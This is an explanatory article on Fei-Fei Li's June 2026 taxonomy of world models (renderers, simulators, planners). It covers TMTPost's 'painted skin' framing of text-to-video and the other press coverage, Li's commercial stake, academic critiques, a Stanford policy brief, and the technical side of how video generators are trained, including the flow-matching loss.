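# Fei-Fei Li's 2026 critique of text-to-video models and the "painted skin" label

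## What Li published in June 2026 and where "painted skin" comes from

A video generator is an AI model that produces video from a text prompt, an image or both. On 3 June 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticised such models in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, an essay she wrote with the team at her company, World Labs. She argued that they make convincing images with no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure, and that nobody should rely on their output to design a building or train a robot. The next day, the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) published a harsher version in Chinese, *李飞飞万字长文刷屏*, which dismissed popular text-to-video as "painted skin" (画皮). The phrase does not appear in Li's essay and comes from an old story about a demon that wears a human skin.

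Li became known two decades ago for ImageNet, a huge database of images that helped make deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) possible. Journalists often call her the "godmother of AI". She is a professor at Stanford University and co-directs its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, according to the notes to the podcast *What Comes After ChatGPT?* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). She co-founded World Labs and was its chief executive when the essay came out.

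The essay continues one from November 2025, in which Li called spatial intelligence, roughly the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space, AI's next frontier and world models the path to it. A world model is a learned model of an environment and how it changes, used to predict, depict or act in it. By June 2026 Li thought the term was badly overloaded, because researchers in computer vision, robotics, reinforcement learning and generative AI all claimed to be building world models but meant different things by it. She proposed sorting the models by output: renderers output pixels for human eyes, simulators output a description of the world that people and programs can compute on, and planners output actions.

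### Li on video generators

Video generators are among the renderers, and Li criticizes them in only a few sentences. She writes in the World Labs essay that a renderer produces "what a viewer would see, not what is". Her example is a drone shot of a city generated from a text prompt. The buildings may look flawless from above, but they fall apart when someone tries to drive through the city. A viewer can't drive through an ordinary clip, so the reader has to imagine asking the model for more frames from ground level. In Li's account, the model has no explicit representation of the buildings, so the new view may contradict the old one.

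Earlier in the essay, she mentions a video model that makes gorgeous but physically impossible flames. She says both this problem and the geometric one arise because renderers optimise for visual plausibility (looking right to a viewer) and not for physical accuracy (having the geometry and motion the real situation would have), and she calls this a ceiling.

Explicit geometry is three-dimensional structure stored in a form that a program can read, such as a mesh (a surface built from small polygons). A network without explicit geometry could still hold three-dimensional information in some other form, and Li's sentence doesn't rule that out. She also calls renderers by far the most commercially mature of her three classes. "The technology is real, and the markets are real," she writes, citing Google's image generator Nano Banana, which has potentially reached hundreds of millions of people.

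Li expects the three classes to merge and does not treat video generators as a dead end. She reasons that rendering a world, simulating it and acting in it require largely the same knowledge. She gives the example of a cup. A model that can draw it from every side should in principle be able to use the same knowledge to work out how the cup moves when someone pushes it. She adds that robotics labs have begun to build on pretrained video models, so that a single model predicts both what will happen and what a robot should do.

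However, the essay offers little evidence. Li reports no tests of video generators and gives no error rates. The drone shot and the flames are illustrations, and the essay includes nothing readers could use to check them.

### The TMTPost headline

The headline translates roughly as "Fei-Fei Li's long essay floods the feeds; viral text-to-video is only 'painted skin'; the real trillion-scale opportunity is here." TMTPost uses the phrase once more in the summary underneath, which describes renderers as visual magicians who can only paint skin (the same two characters, 画皮, serve as noun and verb). A complete Chinese translation of the essay and the English original follow, and 画皮 appears in neither. Chinese writers often put quotation marks around figures of speech, but in a headline that opens with Li's name, they make the phrase look like a quotation from her.

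It is unclear who coined the phrase. The article's byline is a contributor account called Silicon Valley Tech_news. A notice at the end labels the content AI-generated but doesn't specify which parts, so a language model may have come up with the metaphor.

"Painted skin" is the title of a story by Pu Songling in his collection *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*. A scholar named Wang becomes infatuated with a demon disguised as a young woman. Pressbooks' *The Painted Skin*, a course text on the tale and its 2008 film adaptation, describes a cunning creature that takes human form to trick and murder men. In the lines that a user of the language-learning site italki posted beside an English version, a human skin lies spread on a bed. The demon paints it with a coloured brush, throws the brush away, shakes the skin out like clothing, drapes it over its body and turns into the girl. Wang sees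 this and creeps away in terror. The title has since become a common Chinese expression for a human face over a wicked nature.

The image of 画皮 ("painted skin") fits Li's argument in part, because the demon paints the skin to be seen and it convinces anyone who looks only at the surface. But 画皮 also implies deceit, which Li does not allege. She describes the renderer's contract as purely visual, so a film-maker who asks for a drone shot and gets one has not been deceived. TMTPost does allege deceit in its summary, where it calls the surface of such videos extremely deceptive.

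The "painted skin" image also wrongly implies that something is hidden underneath. Pu's skin hides a demon, but Li's complaint is that there is no explicit structure behind the pixels to inspect, so a painted stage set would be a closer comparison. Pu's demon also never becomes a woman, while Li expects renderers and simulators to merge into one kind of model.

Taken literally, the label would also cover one of Li's own products. She classes RTFM, an interactive model from World Labs, as a renderer in the same paragraph as the drone shot. TMTPost had covered RTFM much more favorably at its launch in October 2025, eight months earlier, when *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li Unveils Real-Time Generative 'World Model'* presented it as a breakthrough that could redefine how AI understands and recreates the physical world. According to the article, the model generates realistic two-dimensional images from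 new viewpoints, given one or a few input images.

The "trillion" in the headline comes from an estimate that Li cites in her essay. The chip-maker NVIDIA puts the addressable market for its simulation platform Omniverse above a trillion dollars, counting factories, warehouses, supply chains and users of digital twins (working virtual copies of physical plant) as customers. This is weaker support than the headline implies, because an addressable market is the revenue available if every possible customer bought, not a forecast of sales, and the estimate comes from a company that hopes to make those sales. TMTPost's summary drops the attribution to NVIDIA and presents a trillion-scale industrial market as an established fact, although the translation further down the same page keeps the attribution. The summary is written for technology workers and investors, and it presents the essay as a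 set of signals about where to put money. The headline's contrast between worthless video and lucrative simulation makes sense as investment advice, but Li contrasted two multi-billion-dollar industries, one of which she thought the public had neglected.

### Other outlets

Other Chinese outlets worked from the same text on the same day, and most took a calmer angle. The headline of DeepTech深科技's *李飞飞最新长文* (2026) presents the essay as a taxonomy the field needs, now that video generators, robot companies and NVIDIA all claim the term "world model". DeepTech thought the taxonomy might clear up some of the confusion, and left open whether Li's unified model would ever arrive. Z Finance's *李飞飞最新万字长文* (2026) led with that unified model and announced that its "moment" was arriving. Li is more cautious, calling the model the logical endpoint but listing daunting obstacles to reaching it. The AI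 news site QbitAI (量子位) simply presented her as defining the term in *Just Now, Fei-Fei Li Defines the World Model*.

After TMTPost's, the most dramatic headline came from the technology site Zhidx (智东西). *李飞飞看不下去了！亲自下场“辟谣”世界模型* (2026) translates as "Fei-Fei Li can't stand it any longer! She steps in personally to 'refute rumours' about world models". In her essay, Li objects to the loose use of a word, but she doesn't identify any rumour or accuse anyone of spreading one.

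An article with a sober headline still misreported Li's claim. The science news site ScienceNet carried it on 5 June from the news outlet The Paper, and its title, *李飞飞长文拆解世界模型实现路径* (贾, 2026), mentions only how world models might come about. The reporter attributes the text, slightly abridged, to Li and her team, and has them state that such models do not grasp three-dimensional structure at all. This drops the word "explicit" and so rules out a possibility that Li left open. Zhidx's coverage was more excited but kept the qualifier. The versions are compared below, with the Chinese translated into English.

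| Version | On three-dimensional structure | On the renderer's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World Labs, original | no explicit understanding | the ceiling "matters" |
| TMTPost, summary | no understanding | the limitation is "extremely fatal" |
| TMTPost, translation | no explicit understanding | the ceiling is "very fatal" |
| DeepTech深科技, translation | no explicit understanding | the ceiling "is important" |
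| 智东西 (Zhidx), translation | no explicit grasp | a limit on what renderers can do |
| 贾 (The Paper), paraphrase | no grasp at all | no mention of a ceiling |

The sums of money also grew. Li writes of "multi-billion-dollar industries", 贾 writes of industries on the scale of ten billion dollars, and 智东西 gives a hundred billion without naming a currency.

That August, Leiphone (雷峰网), another technology site, made the same complaint with a milder Chinese idiom. Its *李飞飞押注的空间智能* describes most AI-generated worlds as 中看不中用, good to look at but no use. It blames the lack of a ledger, a record of what the world contains and what each action has changed, which someone can inspect and roll back. This criticism is much closer to Li's argument than the demon image is, because it concerns usefulness and identifies what is missing.

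English-language coverage left out the ghost story. Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (24 June 2026) contrasted Li's essay mainly with chatbots and only briefly with video. It described how researchers and investors were moving from language models to world models, and introduced the taxonomy as Li's attempt to sort out competing visions. It gave renderers one sentence, calling them the most commercially viable kind today but not something anyone can trust to teach robots much. An English-speaking reader would have seen a dispute about definitions, while a Chinese reader who read only TMTPost's headline would have thought a famous scientist had exposed text-to-video as a sham.

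### Li's commercial interest

World Labs builds the kind of model that Li ranks highest. She calls the simulator the most consequential of the three classes and presents Marble, a World Labs product that generates explorable three-dimensional environments, as the company's first move into simulators. She also says World Labs aims to solve the field's "defining open problem", reconciling the demands of all three classes in one architecture. DeepTech深科技 wrote that the essay was also a product manifesto. Li made the connection herself in a Bloomberg interview, which a16z excerpted on social media, when she called the simulator the linchpin of the three and said World Labs was working on it.

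Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm whose partner Martin Casado was an early investor in World Labs, according to the notes to Li, Casado and Torenberg's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025). The firm ran the opening of Li's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* in its newsletter. The excerpt ends before the passage on renderers, so it includes the impossible flames but not the drone shot. The introduction does not mention the firm's stake, though a notice at the end links to a list of its investments.

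Radical Ventures, another backer, was more open about the relationship, introducing its excerpt from Li's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* by calling her its Scientific Partner and World Labs a portfolio company. Its editor cut the drone shot and the phrase "not what is", but kept NVIDIA's trillion-dollar estimate, the paragraph on Marble and the warning against trusting renderers.

*AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that World Labs had raised about $1 billion and that the chip-maker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $8.2 billion in stock. Li is to become AMD's chief scientist under its chief executive, Lisa Su, whom Li described as a friend and an early investor in World Labs.

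This commercial interest is most relevant to Li's claim that simulation matters more than rendering. World Labs had staked its business on that claim, and she supports it with reasoning and a market estimate, not with results. The interest is less relevant to her account of what renderers lack, since she applies it to World Labs's own RTFM as well. She also acknowledges the weaknesses of simulators, the class she favours. She writes that three-dimensional data with physical annotations is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and that AI-generated geometry can look correct while its scale is wrong or its surfaces cut through one another, which produces nonsense when a physics engine runs on it.

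## State, observation and the three kinds of world model

Li takes her three classes of world model from a diagram that textbooks on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) have used for decades. An agent, which can be a person, a robot or a program, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The state is a full description of every object, position, velocity and property at one moment. The agent receives only an observation, a partial view of the state such as a video frame or a sensor reading, and uses it to choose its next action. Li writes in the World Labs essay that the systems people now call world models each output a different part of this loop.

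### The loop in symbols

The formal name for the loop is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the world got there. Two functions describe the world and a third describes the agent:

- The transition model, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when it is in state s and the agent takes action a.
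- The observation model, O(o | s), gives the probability that the agent receives observation o when the world is in state s.
- The policy, π(a | h), gives the probability that the agent takes action a after a history h of observations and actions.

A complete POMDP also has a reward, which scores outcomes, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Li's classes don't depend on either.

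Li's example is a cup on a table. She gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the cup is an opaque mug that weighs 300 grams empty and 600 grams full, the coefficient of friction with the table is 0.2, and a hand gives the mug a short push with an impulse of 0.15 newton-seconds. The mug's starting speed v is the impulse divided by its mass, and it slides v²/(2 × 0.2 × 9.8) metres before stopping. An empty mug starts at 0.5 metres per second and slides 6.4 centimetres. A full one starts at half that speed and slides 1.6 centimetres. This calculation is a transition model that gives one certain outcome for each state. A more realistic model would spread the probability over several stopping points, because nobody knows the friction exactly.

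The observation model turns each state into a picture. If the mug has moved to the right, it appears further right in the frame, and if its handle is on the far side, the handle doesn't appear. From the side, a full mug and an empty one look identical, so no one can work out the state from a single frame. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a similar example of a closed drawer, which looks the same whether it is free or latched until someone pulls it.

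An agent therefore needs a belief b(s), which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After each action a and new observation o, Bayes' rule updates it:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the state the world is probably in after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the mug is equally likely to be full or empty. It pushes the mug, and the camera shows it sliding about 6 centimetres, which is nine times as likely if the mug is empty as if it is full. The agent should now be 90% confident that the mug is empty.

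The policy then chooses an action, such as closing a robot hand gently around a light mug. If the handle is out of sight, a good policy might move the camera first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the same Shanghai team, discusses such cases and points out that an action can be worth taking for the information it brings as well as for its direct result.

### Three kinds of output

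Li defines each class by what comes out of the model.

| Class | Output | Symbol | Output for the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | observations, as pixels for human eyes | o | frames that show the mug sliding |
| Simulator | state that people and programs can compute on | s′ | the mug's new position, speed and orientation |
| Planner | actions, given an observation and a goal | a | the hand movements that pick the mug up |

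Her renderer is not quite what a graphics programmer means by the word. A graphics renderer receives a complete scene and draws it, which is the observation model O(o | s). A video generator receives no scene. It gets a prompt, perhaps some earlier frames and, if it is interactive, the user's actions. The ideal prediction of the next frame o′ is then:

p(o′ | h, a) = Σₛ′ O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

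The sum covers every state that the history allows, with each state advanced under the action and the result drawn as an image and weighted by its probability. A generator with perfect predictions would match this sum, but it could do so without computing the state, the transition and the drawing as separate steps. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) makes the same point about a toy world of moving discs, where a network that predicts frames doesn't have to represent the state. Such a network still could, so the pixels that a model outputs don't show how much of the world it represents inside.

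Li's definition of a simulator is loose in a different way. She asks for a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation, and the "or" means that geometry alone could be enough. A motionless digital copy of the table and mug would qualify, although it contains no rule for what happens after a push. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) adopts Li's three roles but requires more of a simulator. It must accept a structured state, update it under an action, continue over a sequence of actions, and expose a transition law that people and algorithms can inspect and edit.

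### Interactive generators

Some video generators, such as Google's Genie 3, produce frames in real time while a user steers. Li calls them renderers because they output only pixels, however much the user can do. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model should call a video generator while reasoning to picture a scene, and uses Li's classes to sort the candidate generators. Unlike Li, the paper classes Genie-style systems as simulators, because the language model can intervene in the scene and see what happens. It adds that an ordinary text-to-video model may do the same job if the language model watches one clip, changes the prompt and asks for another.

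Li's rule usefully separates letting a user act in a generated world from reporting that world's state, two abilities that systems rarely combine. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 163 papers that built world models, excluding text-to-video models with no interaction or conditional control. They confirmed that 87 of the systems could accept an action, generate the result and then accept another action. Only six let a program look up the state of named things in the scene while the model ran, such as another car's speed or an object's mass. This test is stricter than Li's because it doesn't count depth maps and similar sensor-style outputs, so some of the other systems might count as simulators under her definition.

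Interaction may still change what information a model has to keep. Brodjian and colleagues use the causal state, which is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predicted future under every input that might come next. For example, a model can discard information about the mug's handle if the camera will never move again, but has to keep it if the user might walk round the table.

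Brodjian and colleagues tested this idea in their toy world, where two discs drift across a plane and each frame is a single line of pixels. They trained a small network to predict the next frame, then tried to move a disc by editing the network's internal activity. They scored each edit from −1 (the predicted frame matched the unedited world) to +1 (it matched the edited one) and counted +0.4 or more as a success. In a version with eight pixels per frame, two editing methods that relied on reading the discs' positions out of the network scored only +0.21 and −0.07. When the researchers drew every frame from a new viewpoint, and gave the network that viewpoint only after it had summarised the past, the scores rose to +0.55 and +0.42.

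The gain disappeared when the network had access to the whole history while generating the frame. A moving camera therefore made the network's state more like a simulator's only when the network had to compress that history. The network had about 25 million parameters and its world contained two discs. It is unclear how far the result applies to commercial video models, many of which can use stored activations from earlier frames.

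### Systems with more than one output

World Labs's Marble outputs Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft coloured blobs from which a program can draw views. It also outputs collision meshes, the simplified surfaces a physics engine uses to detect contact. Li wrote in June that Marble dissolves the boundary between renderer and simulator. In July, a Stanford policy brief she co-wrote listed Marble among the renderers.

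Both labels are partly right, because the splats serve mainly to make pictures and the meshes give part of the state. But a mesh of the mug records its shape without its mass, speed or friction with the table, and a separate physics engine has to work out the effect of a push. The Shanghai team warns in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* against mistaking the collision mesh for a complete learned model of physical dynamics. The engine, in turn, cannot calculate anything until someone supplies it with a state. Marble and a physics engine together come much closer to Bai and Xiong's requirements than either does alone.

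Other developers deliberately split the work. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) describes systems in which a game engine or a program stores the state and applies the rules, while a video model turns rough frames into realistic ones. The video model is then also a renderer in the graphics programmer's sense, because it draws a scene that something else has computed. *Programmable World Model* (2026) reports that this separation made the state of the generated world substantially more consistent, including over long runs. If the camera turns away from the mug and back, the program still has the mug's position stored.

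NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is even harder to classify. According to the Shanghai team, one shared model can generate video, predict the effects of actions or output actions for a robot, depending on its configuration. Li expects more models of this kind. Her labels fit them only if each label describes a way of using the model rather than the whole model.

### Academic responses

The Shanghai team calls Li's taxonomy the most influential recent attempt to sort out the term "world model", and restates her classes as three computational roles in the POMDP. The simulator approximates the transition model, the renderer approximates the observation model, and the planner compares possible futures and chooses an action. The roles also use one another's outputs. For example, a planner choosing how to pick up the mug uses the simulator to predict what each grip would do, and may use the renderer to predict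 what the camera would then see.

The team's main objection is that Li classifies world models by their outputs rather than by the internal representation that produces them. One internal model could produce pixels, state or actions, and her taxonomy doesn't specify what that model is or how to build it. The team therefore adds a second axis, which classifies models by whether they represent the world directly in pixels, in a compressed learned code, or in an explicit three-dimensional structure.

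Dreamer learns to act by predicting futures in a compressed representation. That representation is neither a picture nor a state that a person can read, so Dreamer doesn't clearly fit any of Li's classes. The Shanghai team treats it as a simulator combined with a policy.

Li could accept much of this, since she describes the three classes as projections of a single underlying understanding. The objection is a bigger problem for her criticism of video generators, which includes a claim about what the models lack internally. Classifying models by their output can't support that claim. Researchers would need to examine the models' internals, or at least test the models on views and actions that would expose the gap.

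*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ranks models by how strong a claim their developers can defend. A plausible model keeps its state consistent, a controllable one also responds correctly to interventions, and an actionable one also improves decisions. A video generator could rank higher on this scale while still producing only pixels, and in Li's scheme it would still be a renderer.

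Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, objects that none of the three classes covers a model's ability to detect its own errors. He is concerned with power grids, chemical plants and data centres, where one bad action can do irreversible damage. To pass the test he proposes, a model must, for every action, either predict the result within a certified tolerance or report that it can't.

His main example is a system from the early 2010s that controlled a data centre's cooling. It compressed about a hundred temperature readings into roughly ten numbers, predicted how the air would respond to a new setting, and calculated a limit on its error before anyone acted on the prediction. The limit was a few percent for conditions within the range of the system's training data and about ten percent outside it, and the system treated its forecasts as unreliable beyond some tens of seconds. Ghosh admits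 that it worked in a single facility and relied on a linear approximation that fails for many other physical systems.

His position paper still has some unfilled references, but the objection is a good one, and it applies to simulators as much as to renderers. A simulator with the wrong friction coefficient would compute a final position for the mug that was precise to the millimetre but wrong. Li warns of such hidden faults in generated geometry. Output that a program can read still needs checking, although it is easier to check than a video.

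### The Stanford policy brief

Li and colleagues at Stanford presented the three classes of world model to policymakers in July. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that world models raise a question that rules on AI content and AI agents don't cover: whether a learned environment is close enough to reality for its intended use. In their example, a self-driving car trains in a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain, so it may learn to drive too fast. The car will still score well if the developer tests it in the same model.

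The brief recommends testing each kind of model according to its function. A renderer's output for concept art need only look convincing, a simulator for infrastructure planning needs correct geometry and physics, and a planner inside a robot needs repeated trials in varied real conditions. But the brief advises against legal thresholds for each class, because companies could easily game them and the technology could outgrow them. It recommends basing safeguards on where and how people use a system.

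Li seemed to give the classes more weight in an interview that August, Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026). She said that governance requirements vary greatly with what a system does. The two positions are compatible if "what it does" means what the system is used for, not the type of output it produces. A film studio and a car maker could use the same video generator, but only the car maker would need to show that the wet roads it generates are slippery enough.

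Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark that gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. They ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared evaluation methods, and they want people other than the developer to set the test conditions. They would keep rigorous field testing until good methods exist.

### Li's argument in steps

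Li's case against relying on video generators, and for simulation, runs through several paragraphs of her essay. Set out in order, it goes like this:

1. Video generators are renderers.
2. Developers optimise renderers for visual plausibility, not physical accuracy.
3. Renderers carry no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure.
4. So nobody should trust them to design a building or train a robot.
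5. A model that masters simulation can derive both pixels and actions from it, while a model that masters only rendering can produce neither simulation nor action.
6. So simulation is the linchpin.

The opening premise is true by definition, since video generators output pixels, but the claims about plausibility and three-dimensional structure need evidence about how developers train these models and what the models contain.

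The conclusion about buildings and robots also depends on an unstated premise, that both jobs require explicit structure or verified physical accuracy. This is hard to dispute for buildings, since an engineer has to know a beam's thickness and load, and a video supplies neither. It is less clear for robots, because many of them see through cameras, and one could in principle learn from video alone if the video showed the right consequences of its actions. Li herself reports that robotics labs have started to build on pretrained video models.

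Mastering simulation makes it easier to produce pixels and actions, but both still require more. Drawing the mug requires its colour and the lighting as well as its shape and mass. Picking it up requires a goal, a way to search through possible actions, and a way to estimate the state from camera images.

Bai and Xiong generated short programs that predict the effects of actions in four simple control tasks. A planner using these programs succeeded 69% of the time on average, while the same planner succeeded at least 90% of the time with a true physics engine. So good simulation does lead to good actions, at least in these tasks. But Bai and Xiong also reran LeWM, a neural model that plans in a compressed code with no readable state, and it succeeded 74% to 96% of the time, depending on the task. They give these as reference figures, not as a controlled comparison, but the results suggest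 that a planner can do well without a simulator in Li's sense. The Stanford brief similarly concedes that explicit simulation is only one possible path to physical validity, and it mentions newer models that learn to plan directly from visual dynamics.

The claim that rendering alone yields neither simulation nor action is the most contestable, and Li's own example counts against it. She writes that a model able to render a cup from any angle "ought, in principle" to be able to simulate pushing it. A renderer that could predict the right frames for every possible action and viewpoint would have to distinguish a full mug from an empty one whenever the difference could become visible. Some theorists go further and define a system's state by such predictions, an approach that *Physical AI* traces to work on "predictive state representations" in 2002. A perfect interactive renderer would contain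 all the information about the state that could affect a picture, even if no program could read that information directly.

Li's claim is therefore best read as being about existing renderers, which make convincing frames for ordinary prompts but may fail on unusual views and actions. If so, the case for simulation as the linchpin depends on how badly video generators fail and whether better training would fix the failures.

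## How a video generator is trained, and why looking right differs from being right

Li's charge that developers optimise renderers for visual plausibility is a claim about training, and some developers publish little about theirs. ByteDance's report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes tests of a generator that led two public video leaderboards in April, but it doesn't describe the model's network or its loss (the error score that training reduces). Kandinsky Lab's report *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) documents nearly every stage of a model with 29 billion parameters, released in October with free weights. Human judges preferred the look of Seedance 2.0's clips to Kandinsky's, but Kandinsky's recipe is common. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the same combination of parts in four other large models.

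### From clip to latent code and back

Kandinsky makes five-second clips of 121 frames, with sound, from a prompt and, optionally, a starting image. A training clip at 768 × 512 pixels contains about 143 million numbers, three for each pixel in each frame. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) first compresses the clip into a latent code of about three million numbers, arranged in a grid of 31 × 64 × 96 cells with 16 numbers each. Each cell covers eight by eight pixels over four frames, except at the start of the clip, where it covers a single frame. The VAE is trained to produce numbers from which its other half, the decoder, can rebuild the clip, and nobody assigns them a meaning such as colour or distance. Most current generators compress first, but *JVT* (2026) presents a model that works directly on pixels, so the step isn't essential.

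Kandinsky borrows its VAE from an earlier open model, and *HunyuanVideo* (2024) gives the loss its developers used to train it:

Loss = L₁ + 0.1 L_lpips + 0.05 L_adv + 0.000001 L_kl

L₁ measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and rebuilt video. L_lpips compares the two as an image-recognition network encodes them, which matches human judgements of similarity more closely. L_adv comes from a second network that learns to tell rebuilt video from real video, and L_kl keeps the latent numbers in a compact range. So even the compression stage partly rewards looking real. On test videos, the rebuilt frames scored 35.39 decibels, or a typical error of about 4 brightness levels out of 255.

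The generator is a transformer, a network in which each part of the input can use information from the others. Its input is the latent code mixed with random noise and split into 47,616 tokens, each made of four neighbouring cells. Two language encoders turn the prompt into numbers, which every layer of the transformer uses.

To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise. The transformer repeatedly predicts how to change it, and the program takes a small step in that direction each time. The decoder then turns the finished latent code into frames. The full model runs the transformer 100 times per clip, while a faster version that Kandinsky Lab trained to imitate the full model needs 10 runs.

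A separate model enlarges the frames to full HD without using the prompt, sharpening hair and adding fabric texture that the small frames lacked. The Chinese company MiniMax complains that such add-ons can only "guess" at lost detail. Its H3 generator instead produces the clip again at high resolution, using the original prompt and reference material. That should help with small text that the user supplied, but any detail the user didn't supply is still a guess.

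### The flow-matching loss

Kandinsky Lab trains the transformer by flow matching with a mean squared error. *Wan* (2025), the report on another open generator, writes the method out in full. Let x₁ be the latent code of a real clip, x₀ random noise of the same size, c the encoded prompt and t a random number between 0 and 1. Then:

xₜ = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀

v = x₁ − x₀

L = E ‖u(xₜ, c, t) − v‖²

Here xₜ is the noisy mixture, v is the direction from the noise to the clip, and u is the transformer's prediction of that direction. E means an average over clips, noise and values of t. Suppose a single latent number is 2 in the clip and −1 in the noise, and t is 0.25. The mixture is then −0.25 and the correct direction is 3. If the transformer predicts 2.5, the error is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5² = 0.25.

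Every quantity in L comes from pixels, a caption or a random number generator, so no term measures depth, mass or force. Kandinsky's 20 million video scenes contain only footage and AI-written captions, with no such measurements. Li is right that recordings with measured depth are far scarcer than ordinary video, though they do exist. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) surveys models built on data from depth cameras and laser scans.

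The loss still rewards physics indirectly. In real footage a rubber ball bounces, so a network that predicts that the ball stops dead gets the wrong latent numbers and a higher loss. But L weights errors by the area they cover. If the bounce affects 8 of the 47,616 tokens, it accounts for about one six-thousandth of the total, however important it is to the scene.

Developers can change that weighting. To improve lip movements, Kandinsky Lab added a loss term during fine-tuning that covered only faces, and gave it a weight of 1.0, compared with 0.85 for the whole picture. In *PHANTOM*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did something similar for physics. They froze a version of Wan and attached a second branch that predicts how V-JEPA 2 would encode the clip. V-JEPA 2 is a video network whose representations reflect some intuitive physics, such as gravity and collisions. Their loss is the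 usual one plus a weighted error for that prediction. The extra term doesn't directly measure physical quantities such as mass or force, but the model scored better on three physics benchmarks than the generator it was built on. Shen and colleagues attribute poor physics to the usual objective because it doesn't explicitly enforce physical laws. If they are right, the weakness comes from the choice of loss, not from video generation itself.

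### What pixels leave open

A camera records directions, not distances. In the pinhole model, which ignores the lens, an object of width X at distance Z has this width in the image:

x = fX/Z

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, a 4-metre car at 20 metres spans 200 pixels, and so does a 0.4-metre toy car at 2 metres. If the toy is detailed enough and everything is in focus, the two pictures can match. A viewer who sees a road will guess from probability rather than measurement that the car is real, since real cars are more common on roads than toys.

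Camera motion adds information about depth. When the camera slides sideways by a distance b, a stationary object at depth Z shifts across the image by fb/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels.

| Scene | Camera slides | Width in image | Shift in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m car at 20 m | 10 cm | 200 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 0.4 m toy at 2 m | 10 cm | 200 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 4 m car at 20 m | 1 m | 200 pixels | 50 pixels |

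Anyone who knows that the camera moved 10 centimetres can tell the car from the toy. But an ordinary clip doesn't record the camera's path, and a toy filmed with a 10-centimetre slide looks the same as a car filmed with a 1-metre slide. Multiplying every length in the scene, including the camera's path, by the same factor k leaves the image unchanged, because f(kX)/(kZ) = fX/Z.

Several views of a still scene can therefore determine its shape but not its overall scale. If a wall behind the car shifts half as far as the car does, the wall is twice as far away as the car, but it could be 4 metres away or 40. When the car is also moving, its shift combines its own motion with the camera's, and separating the two takes further assumptions.

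Scale has to come from something of known size, such as a door or a person, or from physics. A ball dropped beside the real car accelerates down the image at f × 9.8/Z, or 490 pixels per second squared, compared with 4,900 beside the toy. The ball's acceleration therefore indicates scale, but slow motion can hide the difference. Slowing the toy footage by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10) makes its ball fall at the same rate as the one beside the car, which is why film-makers shoot miniatures at high speed. A training clip that plays at 24 frames per second may have been shot at any frame rate.

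Other properties leave no visible trace. The steel inside a concrete column, like the contents of the opaque mug, can't be seen in any number of outside views.

A viewer can ask only that one possible scene could have produced all the frames of a generated clip, since there is no real car to recover. The buildings in Li's drone shot fail this test when the camera comes down to street level. *PAIWorld* (2026) describes a generator, trained with the same flow-matching loss, for robots with several cameras. It states that learning from data alone which points match across views is not enough for consistent three-dimensional output. The paper uses this claim to justify a different design, so the claim needs independent support. Studies of what generators represent internally test it more directly.

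### Does plausibility set a ceiling?

The flow-matching loss sets no limit at the point where clips look right to people, although Li's word "ceiling" suggests that better training of the same kind eventually stops helping.

Flow matching can produce sharp clips even though minimising squared error trains the network to predict averages. Suppose a ball rolls left in half of the training clips and right in the other half. A network that had to predict the whole clip in one step would minimise its error by producing a blur of both. Flow matching uses the average only for one small step and then recalculates it. Once the latent code is slightly closer to the clips with leftward balls, those clips dominate the average, and the process ends with one sharp ball. Over many runs, half of the balls go each way. With a perfect fit, the generator would draw clips from the same distribution as real footage.

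That distribution contains a lot of information about the state of the world. Write o₁ to o_N for the frames and s₁ to s_N for the states behind them. In the notation used for the mug, with the camera counted as part of the state:

p(o₁…o_N | c) = Σ p(s₁ | c) O(o₁ | s₁) ∏ T(sₖ | sₖ₋₁) O(oₖ | sₖ)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of states, and the product over frames 2 to N. T does not depend on an action here because it averages over whatever the people in the footage do. The states do not appear on the left-hand side, but they make the frames correlated.

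Suppose a generator is trained on clips in which a hand pushes an opaque mug twice with the same force, and half of the mugs are full. A mug slides far both times if it is empty and a short way both times if it is full. A generator that learned the right distances but not the correlation between them would show one long slide and one short slide in half of its clips, as if the mug had filled or emptied itself between pushes, though each slide would look fine on its own. A generator that matched the full distribution would never do this, so it would have to keep track of something equivalent to the mug's weight between pushes. This is the best argument against a ceiling, and it fits Li's own remark in the World Labs essay that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time".

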